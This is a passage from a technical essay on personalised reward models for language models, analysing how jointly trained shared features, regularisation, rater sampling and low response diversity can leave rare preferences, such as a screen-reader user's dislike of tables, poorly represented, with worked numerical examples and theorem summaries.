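averaged over the users who supply the data. If $G$ has full rank, no change to the features can escape the notice of all users at once, so their choices pin the features down wherever this matters for picking the best response. The system's total regret, meaning the reward lost by not giving users their favourite responses, then stays bounded however long it runs. A weaker condition is also enough: the users' weights need to cover only those directions that can change which response is best. When even this fails, Kang proves that for any learner in a broad class, regret in the worst case grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

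The theorem assumes that every user's reward is an exact weighted sum of the true features. It measures regret on the same users who supply the data, so it gives no guarantee for a new user with a criterion of their own. $G$ can also have full rank when very few raters hold a minority preference. If 99% of raters have weights $(1, 1)$ and 1% have weights $(1, -1)$, $G$ has full rank, but its eigenvalues are 1.98 and 0.02. An error in the difference between brevity and casualness then has 1/99 as much effect on the average squared reward as an equally large error in their sum.

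### When weights cannot be negative

LoRe requires weights that are non-negative and sum to one, so a person's reward can only be a weighted average of the features. Bose and colleagues write that these features, or basis functions, "span the space of individual reward models", but the weighted averages are a much smaller set than the span. This set can exclude people whose criteria the features measure perfectly.

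Suppose a LoRe model has learned exactly two features, brevity and casualness, from raters who liked both to varying degrees. The agreement formula gives the best that each type of model can do for three new users:

| New user's weights on brevity and casualness | Unrestricted weights | Non-negative weights summing to one |
|---|---|---|
| $(0.8, -0.6)$: likes short, formal answers | 100% | 80% |
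| $(-1, 0)$: likes long answers | 100% | 50% |
| $(-0.6, -0.8)$: likes long, formal answers | 100% | 30% |

Random guessing would predict the last user's preferences better than LoRe does. LoRe cannot treat this user as indifferent by setting all the weights to zero, because the weights must sum to one.

LoRe can avoid the problem with one more feature. If a third feature penalises both brevity and casualness, someone who likes long answers can put half their weight on it and half on casualness, so that the casualness cancels and a preference for length remains. In general, $d$ criteria need at least $d + 1$ features for non-negative weights to reach every direction of preference. But learning the extra feature improves the fit to the training data only if some raters dislike what the others like. So the restriction is slight, as Barreto and colleagues say, when the raters hold opposing views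 on every criterion, but it can be severe when they all lean the same way.

The published tests would not easily reveal this. Bose and colleagues constructed some test users by averaging ten existing reward models with random non-negative weights, so those users all fitted the restriction by design. Chen and colleagues likewise placed their simulated users at the prototypes or between them. Bose and colleagues also tested LoRe on real people, from PRISM and from a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. These people might not fit the restriction, but the paper reports only accuracy averaged over users, which could hide poor accuracy for a few of them.

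### Criteria that few raters or none held

If no rater's choices depended on tables, the training loss does not reward learning a feature that detects them, even when the model has more features than it needs to fit its raters. The network might still learn something useful by accident, since it starts from a language model that already distinguishes tables from prose. Otherwise, the model can predict Femi's choices only from features that happen to correlate with tables. If brevity has a correlation of 0.5 with the absence of tables, the model can agree with Femi at most 67% of the time, and it will treat Femi as someone who likes short answers.

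Training can learn a feature for a criterion when raters' choices depended on it, whatever their reasons. Suppose no rater uses a screen reader, but many find tables ugly and many others find them handy. Training can then learn a feature for tables, and screen-reader users like Emil and Femi need only put a large negative weight on it. A group can therefore be well represented even if no rater belongs to it. But hiring raters from a group helps little if the pairs they judge never differ in what that group cares about.

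Suppose a few raters in a thousand dislike tables. An RFM can represent their criterion with a single feature, but training may not learn that feature, because it adds little to the average fit and competes with features that many raters need. Training may also learn it only partly. If the learned feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the true criterion and none with brevity, Emil's best achievable agreement rises from 70% to 76%, and Femi's from 50% to 67%.

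### Preferences that depend on context or on combinations

Hana wants short answers to programming questions and long answers to everything else. If half of all prompts are about programming and the only relevant feature is brevity, any weight that suits Hana on one half is wrong on the other, so the model's predictions match Hana's preferences 50% of the time. The formula can represent such preferences, because features can depend on the prompt. With one feature for brevity in answers about programming and another for brevity elsewhere, Hana's weights are $(1, -1)$. But training will separate the two features only if some raters weight them differently, because if everyone who likes short answers likes them everywhere, one brevity feature explains all the data.

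A combination of criteria can also need its own feature. Someone who wants short answers to be casual and long ones to be formal cares about the product of brevity and casualness. No weighted sum of the two equals their product, so the model needs a feature for the product. Barreto and colleagues discuss an example from earlier work in which one rater likes both very short and very long responses but nothing in between. Both extremes also have supporters in data from two other raters, one who always prefers the shorter response and one who always prefers the longer. A single length feature represents those two raters perfectly but does not represent the first at all.

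A taste for the middle looks just as awkward but needs only one extra feature. Suppose a person's ideal length is $m$ and their reward falls with the squared distance from it. Then

$$-(\ell - m)^2 = 2m\,\ell - \ell^2 - m^2.$$

The last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels and leaves a weighted sum of two features, $\ell$ and $\ell^2$, with weights $2m$ and $-1$. These two features can represent any ideal length. One version of Chen and colleagues' model assumes that each person has an ideal point in a space of learned qualities, and the same algebra turns it into a linear model with one added feature. In a second version, the ideal point also changes with the prompt. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula.

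A preference that depends on context or on a combination behaves like a separate criterion. The features can express it if enough raters' choices depended on the same context or combination. Otherwise, it adds to the residual.

### Two claims about people outside the majority

Barreto and colleagues write that their model can adapt to people even if their preferences "are not reflected in the training data". This is true if "preferences" means a person's whole pattern of likes and dislikes, since a pattern can be new even when each like and dislike in it appears in the data. Their main experiments test this case. They constructed users who like or dislike each of 13 measurable properties of a text, which allows 8,192 patterns. By default, they used 60 of these users as raters, and a new user had only about a 5% chance of matching any rater on all 13 properties. But on average 42 of the 60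 raters liked any given property and 18 disliked it, so each individual like and dislike was well represented in the data.

If "preferences" means a criterion that no rater held, the claim is false except where other features correlate with that criterion. The paper's description of training supports this. Barreto and colleagues want features common to the raters because such features should also suit the wider population. That is sensible for most new users, but it disadvantages anyone whose criterion is rare.

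Their broader argument is that today's reward models reflect average preferences and so exclude "outlier" ones, while adaptive models can include minority views. As a comparison with a single reward model, this is a strong argument. An RFM can always give a new user the average rater's weights, so the best weights for that user cannot do worse than the average ones. They may do far better, even for someone the model represents only in part. Suppose the average rater values brevity and casualness equally, and Gus wants long answers without tables, with weights $(-0.6, 0, 0.8)$. The average weights predict only 36% of Gus's choices, while Gus's own best weights predict 70%, although the model still has no feature for tables. Femi gains nothing, with 50% either way. (With only a few comparisons, fitted weights can still turn out worse than the average ones.)

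| Unusual preference | Can an RFM's features express it? | Can they improve on a single reward model? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare weights on common criteria | Yes, if raters traded the criteria off differently | Yes, often by a lot |
| A criterion no rater held | Only through correlated features | Mainly on the person's other tastes |
| A criterion a few raters held | Yes, if training learned a feature for it | As far as that feature is accurate |
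| A preference that depends on context or a combination | Yes, if a feature captures that context or combination | As far as that feature is accurate |

Evidence from other personalised reward models conflicts on whether small groups do worse. *PAFO* (2026) argues that a personalised model trained on everyone's data tends to learn the majority's preferences and is inadequate for users whose preferences are rare in the data. To address this, it continues training a copy of the model on the minority group's comparisons, which requires knowing who belongs to the group.

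*P-GenRM* (2026) reports more even results on PRISM. It sorts the data into groups of 18 to 930 samples. Accuracy is 65.3% over all samples and 65.2% when every group counts equally. The standard deviation of accuracy across groups is four percentage points, no more than chance would produce in groups of this size. This is good evidence that small groups need not do worse. However, the groups are prototypes that the method uses to describe users. People with a preference that no prototype captures would be scattered among the groups, where average accuracy could hide poor results for them.

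Barreto and colleagues don't want to accommodate every minority view, so they recommend that the rules for collecting data separate genuine disagreement on subjective matters from denial of facts and from departures from prevalent ethical norms or scientific consensus. The preference model cannot make this distinction, because a preference for being told that vaccines don't work can be a feature with a weight like any other. They see the language model as a second safeguard, since if it produces only accurate and ethical candidates, choosing among them mostly affects matters such as style.

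The distinction is easy to defend for matters of fact. It is harder for ethical norms, because a norm is prevalent when most people accept it, and some groups are in the minority because they don't accept it. Strict rules can also remove harmless disagreement. Chen and colleagues argue that raters who follow a detailed rubric end up reporting the rubric's criteria instead of their own. In Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of preferences between generated images whose raters worked from a rubric, people disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 training pairs that more than one user had labelled. A rubric can therefore keep a criterion out of the data even when some raters hold it.

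## Why joint training can drop a rare criterion

Suppose five raters in a hundred share Femi's dislike of tables and care about nothing else. A single feature would represent them completely, but training may not learn it. The argument goes like this:

1. The model has a limited number of features.
2. Training picks the features that minimise a loss added up over all comparisons or all raters.
3. A feature for a criterion that few raters hold lowers this sum only a little.
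4. So if there are more criteria than features, the features go to the criteria that many raters hold.

The model has a limited number of features so that raters must share them. Barreto and colleagues recommend choosing that number carefully or using regularisation, which adds penalties that keep a model simple.

The published losses are also sums of this kind. RFM sums over comparisons, while LoRe sums over raters and weights each rater equally. If the five raters make 20 comparisons each and the other 95 make 50 each, the five get 5% of the weight in LoRe but only 2% in RFM. Neither loss gives extra weight to raters whom the model fits badly.

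Representing a rare criterion may lower the total loss only a little, but the amount depends on how strongly people hold the criterion and on how the loss measures errors.

### Two features for three criteria

With squared error, we can calculate exactly which features the model would learn. Suppose it is trained on each rater's true reward differences, which give more information than choices would. Three criteria, A, B and C, vary independently between responses, each with variance 1. Of 100 raters, 60 care only about A, 35 only about B and five only about C, all with weight 1. The model can learn only two features, each a weighted sum of the criteria.

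The two features span a plane in the three-dimensional space of weight vectors. The model's best fit to a rater is the point on this plane closest to the rater's true weight vector $w_h$, and the squared error is the squared distance between them. If the matrix $P$ projects onto the plane, the average error is

$$\mathbb{E}_h\,\|w_h - P w_h\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\big((I-P)\,G\big), \qquad G = \mathbb{E}_h\big[w_h w_h^\top\big] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.60 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0.35 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0.05\end{pmatrix}.$$

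$G$ is the matrix from Kang's theorem. The error is smallest when the plane contains the eigenvectors of $G$ with the two largest eigenvalues, and it then equals the third eigenvalue. So training keeps A and B. The average error is only 5% of the variance in rewards, but all of it comes from the five raters who care about C, and the model predicts their choices no better than chance.

Training gives the second feature entirely to B and leaves out C, the five raters' criterion, because mixing in any of C would raise the average error. If a share $s$ of the feature goes to C, the error is $0.05 + 0.30s$, which is smallest at $s = 0$. An equal mixture would capture half the variance in both groups' rewards and allow 75% agreement with each, but it would raise the average error from 5% to 20%.

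Making the features nonlinear would not help. When criteria are uncorrelated, any one feature's squared correlations with them add up to at most one, whether or not the feature is linear.

Because $G$ contains squared weights, a criterion counts the same whether raters like or dislike it. If 30 of the 60 raters liked A and 30 disliked it, its eigenvalue would still be 0.60. In the same way, Ada and Ben both helped train the feature for brevity.

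Averaging the squares also obscures how a loss is distributed among raters. Suppose all 100 raters held some other criterion at 22% of full strength, half liking it and half disliking it. It would contribute 0.05 to $G$, the same as C. Dropping either criterion would produce the same average error, but dropping the other one would lose a small part of every rater's preferences, while dropping C would lose all of five raters' preferences.

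### A small group with strong preferences

If the five raters hold C three times as strongly, its eigenvalue becomes $0.05 \times 3^2 = 0.45$, which is more than B's 0.35. Training now keeps A and C and drops B, so the features no longer represent the preferences of the 35 raters who care about B. Under squared error, training can therefore keep a rare criterion if its holders care about it enough, which here means more than $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6, times the original strength.

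Real training fits choices with the logistic loss, which gives strong preferences much less extra weight. In the Bradley–Terry model, a stronger preference only makes a rater's choices more consistent. Suppose the two responses in every pair differ by one unit on each criterion. A rater with weight 1 picks the response favoured by their criterion 73% of the time, and a rater with weight 3 does so 95% of the time. Without a feature for the criterion, the loss per comparison is $\log 2 = 0.693$ for both. Adding the feature lowers the loss to 0.582 for the first rater and 0.191 for the second. Tripling the strength multiplies the benefit by 4.5, from 0.111 to 0.502, instead of by 9.

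| Feature for | Raters who need it | Benefit per rater | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, held with weight 1 | 35 | 0.111 | 3.9 |
| C, held with weight 3 | 5 | 0.502 | 2.5 |

Here the feature for B lowers the logistic loss more, which reverses the squared-error result. When preferences are weak, the logistic loss is nearly quadratic and the eigenvalues are a good guide. As preferences get stronger, the number of people who hold a criterion matters more relative to how strongly they hold it. Each choice carries limited information, so a small group cannot gain much influence by having intense preferences.

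In a neural network, gradient descent also may not find the best features. If everyone holds their criterion equally strongly, the total gradient towards a feature for A is about 12 times as large at the start of training as the gradient towards one for C. The network will therefore probably learn A first, and a developer who stops training once average accuracy levels off may stop before it learns C. But some criteria are easy to learn. A language model has to handle the characters that mark out a table to write one, so a feature for tables may need much less data than a feature for, say, condescension.

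### Why adding features may not be enough

Adding a third feature solves the problem in the squared-error example, since the error is then zero for all 100 raters. The argument for dropping C applies only when features are scarce, and RFM's 32 may seem like enough.

But regularisation can remove a rare criterion even when the model has enough features to represent it. A common penalty adds up the squares of the raters' weights and of the coefficients that define the features. In the example with 100 raters of equal strength, this penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each singular value of the table of weights, and any singular value smaller than that amount becomes zero. The singular values are the square roots of the group sizes, about 7.7, 5.9 and 2.2.

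| Amount subtracted | Preference for A kept | Preference for B kept | Preference for C kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 87% | 83% | 55% |
| 2 | 74% | 66% | 11% |
| 2.5 | 68% | 58% | 0% |

A penalty that only weakens the common preferences can remove the rare one entirely. A penalty of the same size has less effect when each rater provides more comparisons.

The effect carries over to new users. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) analyses models with such a penalty but no fixed limit on the number of features. It explains that training gives larger scores to features that were important for the training data, so a model with a limit on the size of its weights relies on those features more heavily. In the example, with 1 subtracted, relying on C incurs about 5.5 times as much penalty for a new user as relying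 equally on A. If the developer also penalises new users' weights, as Freedman does, the model will be slow to learn that someone cares about C.

Without a penalty, the problem is too little data. If each rater makes 50 comparisons, 3,000 comparisons help the network learn to recognize A in text, but only 250 help it learn C. A spare feature may then fit chance patterns in those 250 comparisons instead of C.

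### Task diversity

A body of theory on shared features asks how well features learned from one set of tasks will serve a new one. Here a task is to predict one person's choices. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, define when a set of training tasks is diverse enough for this. Take any candidate features $\hat\phi$, and fit the best weights on them for each task. Let $\bar{D}(\hat\phi)$ be the average extra loss on the training tasks compared with using the true features, and let $D_{\max}(\hat\phi)$ be the extra loss on the worst new task in some class. The training tasks are $(\nu, \epsilon)$-diverse if, for every $\hat\phi$,

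$$D_{\max}(\hat\phi) \;\le\; \frac{\bar{D}(\hat\phi)}{\nu} + \epsilon.$$

Features that suit the raters on average must also suit every new user in the class when $\nu$ is large, but they can be a very poor fit for at least one of them when $\nu$ is small.

For logistic regression with linear features, $\nu$ is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of $G$, which Tripuraneni and colleagues write as $\tilde\nu$. Suppose there are $T$ raters with $n$ comparisons each, a new user with $n_{\text{new}}$ comparisons, $p$ input numbers and $d$ features. They prove that, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the new user's expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most

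$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\tilde\nu}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p\,d^2}{nT}} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\right) + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n_{\text{new}}}}\right),$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem requires $\tilde\nu > 0$, weight vectors of bounded length, well-behaved inputs, at least a constant times $p + \log T$ comparisons per rater and at least a constant times $d$ from the new user. For neural-network features, they prove a bound with the same factor $1/\tilde\nu$, but for squared loss.

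In the example with equal strengths, $\tilde\nu = 0.05$, so the factor is 20. If the raters were split evenly between A, B and C, the factor would be 3. The uneven pool would need about 44 times as many comparisons per rater to bring the part of the bound that comes from training down to the same level. More comparisons from the new user wouldn't reduce that part.

This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that training will learn C badly. It also covers the worst new user, and someone who cares only about A may do much better. Moreover, the theorem assumes that the model has enough features to represent the true ones. It therefore applies to the example with three features, where the difficulty is estimating C, but not to the version with two, where C has no feature. (If no rater's weights use a direction at all, Tripuraneni and colleagues note, transfer to a new task that depends on it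 is impossible.)

Du and colleagues prove a related result for squared error. Their diversity condition is that the smallest squared singular value of the table of training weights is at least a constant times $T/d$, so the raters must cover all $d$ directions about equally. In the example, it is 5, while $T/d$ is 33. With linear features and noise variance $s^2$, their theorem bounds the average excess error on new tasks, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by a constant times

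$$s^2\left(\frac{d\,p\,\log(\kappa n)}{c\,n\,T} + \frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n_{\text{new}}}\right).$$

Here $\kappa$ is the ratio of the inputs' largest variance in any direction to their smallest. The constant $c$ measures how well the training inputs cover the new task's inputs. In every direction, the training inputs must vary at least $c$ times as much as the new task's inputs.

This theorem's average is over new tasks whose weights do not strongly favour any direction. If most real users care about A, their weights are not spread out this way. For a particular new task, Du and colleagues give a separate bound, which they describe as at most $d$ times larger. With 32 features, the guarantee for a specific person like Femi could be 32 times weaker than the guarantee for the average user.

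Both theorems also require each rater to make more comparisons than there are input dimensions, up to constants. LoRe's linear map has 4,096 input dimensions, but real raters typically make a few dozen comparisons. The theorems are therefore better used to explain why uneven coverage is harmful than to predict how large the errors will be.

### Groups of equal size

The squared-error example is a form of principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises data using the few directions that reproduce it with the least total squared error. In *The Price of Fair PCA*, Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) tested whether PCA reproduces different groups' data equally accurately. On a collection of face photographs, it reproduced women's faces less accurately than men's. With 20 directions, the gap was as large as 10% of the total error. The collection contains more men, but a gap remained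 when the researchers sampled men and women with equal probability.

Even a large group can be poorly represented if its members have different criteria. Suppose 50 raters all care about A, while the other 50 split into ten groups of five, each with its own criterion. The eigenvalue for A is 0.50 and the other ten are 0.05 each. With three features, the first 50 raters lose nothing and the second 50 lose 80% on average. Recruiting equal numbers from two populations therefore doesn't guarantee them equal representation.

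Samadi and colleagues propose a different objective. They define a group's loss as its error minus the error it would have with the best $d$ directions for that group alone. Fair PCA then minimises the larger of the two groups' average losses:

$$\min_{\text{rank}(U)\le d}\;\max\left\{\frac{\text{loss}(A, U_A)}{|A|},\; \frac{\text{loss}(B, U_B)}{|B|}\right\},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are now the two groups' data and $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the approximations to them. They prove that the two average losses are equal at any optimum. They also give an efficient algorithm that returns either an optimal solution with $d$ dimensions or a solution with $d+1$ dimensions, equal losses and a maximum loss no higher than the optimum for $d$. This is the "one extra dimension" of the paper's subtitle. For $k$ groups, the algorithm needs at most $d + k - 1$ dimensions to match the optimum for $d$, although the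 groups' losses may then differ.

We can apply the objective to two groups of raters, the 95 who care about A or B and the five who care about C. With two features, the fair solution keeps A and makes the second feature a mixture that captures 73% of the variance for C and 27% for B. Both groups then lose 27% on average, compared with an overall average of 5% under ordinary training. But the larger group's loss falls entirely on the 35 raters who care about B, who lose 73%, while the 60 who care about A lose nothing. If we instead treat the holders of A, B and C as three groups, each group loses a third.

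The result therefore depends on how the groups are defined, and the method requires knowing each person's group. If the model can have a third feature, adding it is better, since three features bring everyone's loss to zero. A later method, *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (2025), adds directions one by one and is designed to make each addition equally fair. On a dataset about criminal defendants, it kept the two groups' incremental losses equal for every number of directions below eight. The method would suit a developer who hasn't yet decided how many features to use.

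### When the compared responses do not differ

All of this assumes that the compared responses differ on every criterion. If they never differ on one, no rater's choices can reveal it, even if every rater holds it and the model has more features than it needs. In the squared-error example, each eigenvalue must be multiplied by how much the criterion varies between the compared responses. If A varied less than a twelfth as much as C, A's eigenvalue would fall below C's 0.05, even though 60 raters care about A. In the theorem of Du and colleagues, low variation on a criterion likewise makes $c$ small and the bound large.

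*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) investigated how often this happens. In one example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the language model rarely writes replies that affirm faith, a dataset of its responses may contain no comparison that could distinguish the two groups.

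They first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. One was a language model's default response, one was balanced, and two came from opposite ends of a scale of values. Most prompts used one of two scales from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. People within each country differed widely on both.

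Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and only 41% of people had preferences within the range the models covered. When they sampled four responses from one model, as developers do when collecting comparisons, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response and 30% a survival response. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably increase the variety of values.

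The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch. The main analysis leaves out every time someone chose the default response, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Since the default usually reflected secular-rational or self-expression values, this removes many choices that favoured what the models already write. When Zhang and colleagues included these choices, preferences shifted towards self-expression, but a substantial share of people in every country still leaned towards survival values.

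Their training experiment tests the effect of too little variety among responses separately from the effect of a criterion being rare. They took prompts from PRISM and used GPT-4o to label the preferred response according to a single value, such as tradition, so in effect every rater held the same criterion. They then trained language models on these labels. With ordinary responses, the fine-tuned models expressed the value better than the original model only about half the time, even when the responses came from 21 different models. The shared criterion had almost no effect because many of the choices were between responses that barely differed on it.

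As a remedy, they tested negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. They did this by giving one model a short instruction: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%. Models fine-tuned on the new sets won about 70% to 90% of the time. Results also improved for secular-rational and self-expression values, since a choice between two secular answers doesn't show whether someone prefers secular answers.

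GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the trained models, so its mistakes could make the success rates look better than they are. On 120 comparisons labelled by hand, its accuracy was 86% for the first scale and 78% for the second. But the same judge produced near-chance results with ordinary responses, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The experiment trained language models directly and did not fit shared reward features, but the conclusion should also apply to those features, because a feature also receives no useful training signal from responses that do not differ on it.

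Zhang and colleagues used this way of sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For the first message of each conversation, raters chose among three deliberately varied responses and one default response. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The dataset also has several properties that help with learning shared features:

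| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The overlap between raters suits PReF's training method, and more comparisons per rater make it easier to tell an unusual preference from careless clicking.

Asking a language model for diverse values varies its responses only in the ways it associates with that request. Four responses could range from devout to secular and all contain a table, and Emil and Femi would still be unable to show what they want. A developer who knew about screen readers could ask for varied formats as well. For criteria that nobody has thought of, people's own words may work better. In an exploratory study before the main survey, Zhang and colleagues let participants describe the response they wanted if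 none of the options suited them, and in Community Alignment raters explained 44% of their choices in writing. A rater could use either kind of comment to object to tables, even if every response had one.

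## How many raters are needed and what the error bound guarantees

Training cannot learn a dislike of tables from raters' choices or comments unless some rater dislikes tables. Suppose a developer draws $m$ raters at random from a population in which a group has share $q$. Each draw misses the group with probability $1-q$, so the whole pool misses it with probability

$$(1-q)^m.$$

Barreto and colleagues use 60 raters by default in their experiments. If raters are drawn at random, the chance that the pool includes no one from a group making up 2% of the population is $0.98^{60} = 0.30$. There is a 36% chance that it includes exactly one member, in which case the model cannot separate what the group has in common from what is peculiar to that person.

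A developer needs roughly $3/q$ raters to be 95% sure of including at least one member of a group that makes up a fraction $q$ of the population. That is about 150 raters for a 2% group and 3,000 for a group of one in a thousand. To be equally sure of including at least ten members of the 2% group, the developer needs nearly 800.

The number of raters varies a lot, and a large dataset can come from very few people. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses about 3,750 comparisons of Reddit summaries from each of 40 raters. It treats half of these raters as new users, so the shared part of the model learns from 20 people. Zhang and colleagues report 115 raters for HH, an older dataset of 169,352 comparisons about helpful and harmless responses.

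| Rater pool | Raters | Chance of missing a 2% group | Chance of missing a 0.1% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, training half | 20 | 67% | 98% |
| Barreto and colleagues' default | 60 | 30% | 94% |
| HH | 115 | 10% | 89% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | under 0.1% | 22% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | under 0.1% | 3% |

The percentages assume random draws, but developers usually recruit through labelling companies and crowdwork sites. If members of the 2% group are half as likely as other people to sign up, the chance that 60 raters include none of them rises from 30% to about 55%. If the labelling site doesn't work with a screen reader, people like Emil will be missing however large the pool is. Location also has a large effect. In the general part of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human comparisons, raters in Italy and South Korea each account for less than 0.05%.

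Outsiders often cannot check who is missing from a rater pool. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. The papers usually reported how researchers recruited annotators but often left out the annotators' social background and language proficiency. Even a complete demographic table would probably not record whether annotators use screen readers.

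### What the bound covers

We learn less about a population from a hundred judgements by ten people than from one judgement each by a hundred people, because a person's judgements tend to resemble one another. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) gives an example from DICES, a dataset of safety judgements about chatbot conversations. For one measure of error, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis tracked each rater's behaviour across items.

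Barreto and colleagues work out what this dependence means for reward models. Take a reward model $c$ that receives the user's identity as an input, and suppose the developer fixed it before seeing the data. Let $L_D(c)$ be its average loss over the whole population and $L_S(c)$ its average loss on $n$ comparisons from each of $m$ randomly drawn raters. Their Proposition 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

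$$|L_D(c) - L_S(c)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

The two variances describe how the model's loss varies:

- $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss from one comparison to the next for the same person, averaged over people.
- $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of people's average losses. It is zero if the model serves everyone equally well.

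Barreto and colleagues cap the logistic loss and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. The proof depends only on that range, so the same bound holds for the share of choices a model gets wrong. If a model is wrong about 24% of the time, and its error rate varies across people with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, then $V_{\text{between}}$ is about 0.02 and $V_{\text{within}}$ is about 0.16.

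With 60 raters and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.171 for one comparison per rater, 0.090 for ten and 0.076 for a hundred. With unlimited comparisons per rater, it falls only to 0.074. More comparisons reduce the uncertainty about these 60 raters, but the raters are still only a sample. Adding raters shrinks both variance terms, so the bound falls to zero roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, even with one comparison each.

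The proof first averages each rater's $n$ losses into one number. These $m$ numbers are independent, although the individual comparisons are not, and each has expected value $L_D(c)$. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded independent numbers can stray from its expected value, then gives

$$P\big(|L_D(c) - L_S(c)| > \epsilon\big) \;\le\; 2\exp\left(-\frac{m\epsilon^2}{2v + \tfrac{2}{3}\epsilon}\right),$$

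where $v$ is the variance of one rater's average. By the law of total variance, $v = V_{\text{within}}/n + V_{\text{between}}$: averaging over $n$ comparisons divides the first part by $n$ and leaves the second unchanged. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives a quadratic equation in $\epsilon$, and its larger root is the bound.

### Choosing a model after seeing the data

In practice, the developer picks the model that fits the data best, and some models fit well by luck. Proposition 2 accounts for this by limiting how much worse the chosen model can be, on average over the population, than the best model in the class. The formula is about twice that of Proposition 1, with $\ln(2/\delta)$ replaced by $\ln(2|C_\alpha|/\delta)$ and an extra $4\alpha$. Here $|C_\alpha|$ is the smallest number of models such that every model in the class has a loss within $\alpha$ of one of them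 on every possible comparison. The variances are those of the model in the class whose loss varies most.

Barreto and colleagues point out that the error bound depends on $|C_\alpha|$ only through its logarithm, so a developer can use a much richer class of models. But their general estimate of that logarithm is the number of possible users, times the number of possible prompts with pairs of responses, times $\ln(1/\alpha)$. For their constructed population of 8,192 possible users, it would take about 40,000 raters to bring the error bound below 1, the largest possible loss, even with a single pair of responses and no variance.

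They mention that tighter bounds are possible and prove one for logistic regression that does not include the number of users. That model combines descriptions of the user, the prompt and the responses into one list and gives each entry a fixed weight. The user's entries add the same amount to the total whatever the responses contain, so the model cannot represent two users who value brevity differently, as an RFM can. Proposition 2 is therefore more useful for seeing what the error depends on than for calculating how many raters to hire.

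### More raters or more comparisons each

Suppose a developer can pay for $k = nm$ comparisons in total. The variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right) = \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{k} + \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{m}.$$

The budget fixes the first term, and only more raters reduce the second. The bound is therefore smallest with one comparison per rater, and Barreto and colleagues suggest sampling as many raters as there are comparisons. With the same variances as before and a budget of 6,000 comparisons, the options look like this:

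| Raters | Comparisons each | Bound | Chance of missing a 1% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0.076 | 55% |
| 600 | 10 | 0.023 | 0.2% |
| 6,000 | 1 | 0.015 | under 0.1% |

Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting so many raters may not be feasible. A more basic problem for an RFM is that one comparison is not enough to learn a rater's weights. Training can fit a choice of either response by pointing the weight vector in one direction or its opposite. The best achievable loss is the same either way, so the choice contains no information about which features are good. (In LoRe, a single choice contains some information because the weights cannot change sign.) A few more comparisons are not enough either, because 32 weights can usually fit that many answers whatever the features measure, as in Femi's case.

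The bound doesn't reflect this, because Proposition 1 applies to a model in which every user's weights are already fixed. Barreto and colleagues also assume that the developer draws raters with replacement. The developer can then draw the same person many times and gradually collect enough comparisons from them, but almost nobody is drawn twice when the developer recruits from millions of people.

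*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows that one comparison per person identifies the average weight vector, given enough people, but not how the weights vary. This result assumes that the features are already known, that each person's weight vector has length 1, and that the developer can ask about any direction in feature space. Suppose half the population are like Ada, who always prefers the shorter answer, and half are like Ben, who always prefers the longer. Every question splits the votes evenly. The same would happen if half the population liked casual answers and the other half disliked them, so single comparisons can't distinguish the two populations.

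Asking each person a second question distinguishes the two populations. In the first population, someone who picks a short answer once will do so again, while in the second, a person's first choice doesn't predict their next one. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the matrix $G = \mathbb{E}[w w^\top]$, whose eigenvectors determined which criteria training kept in the squared-error example. Two comparisons per person also identify the entire distribution of weights.

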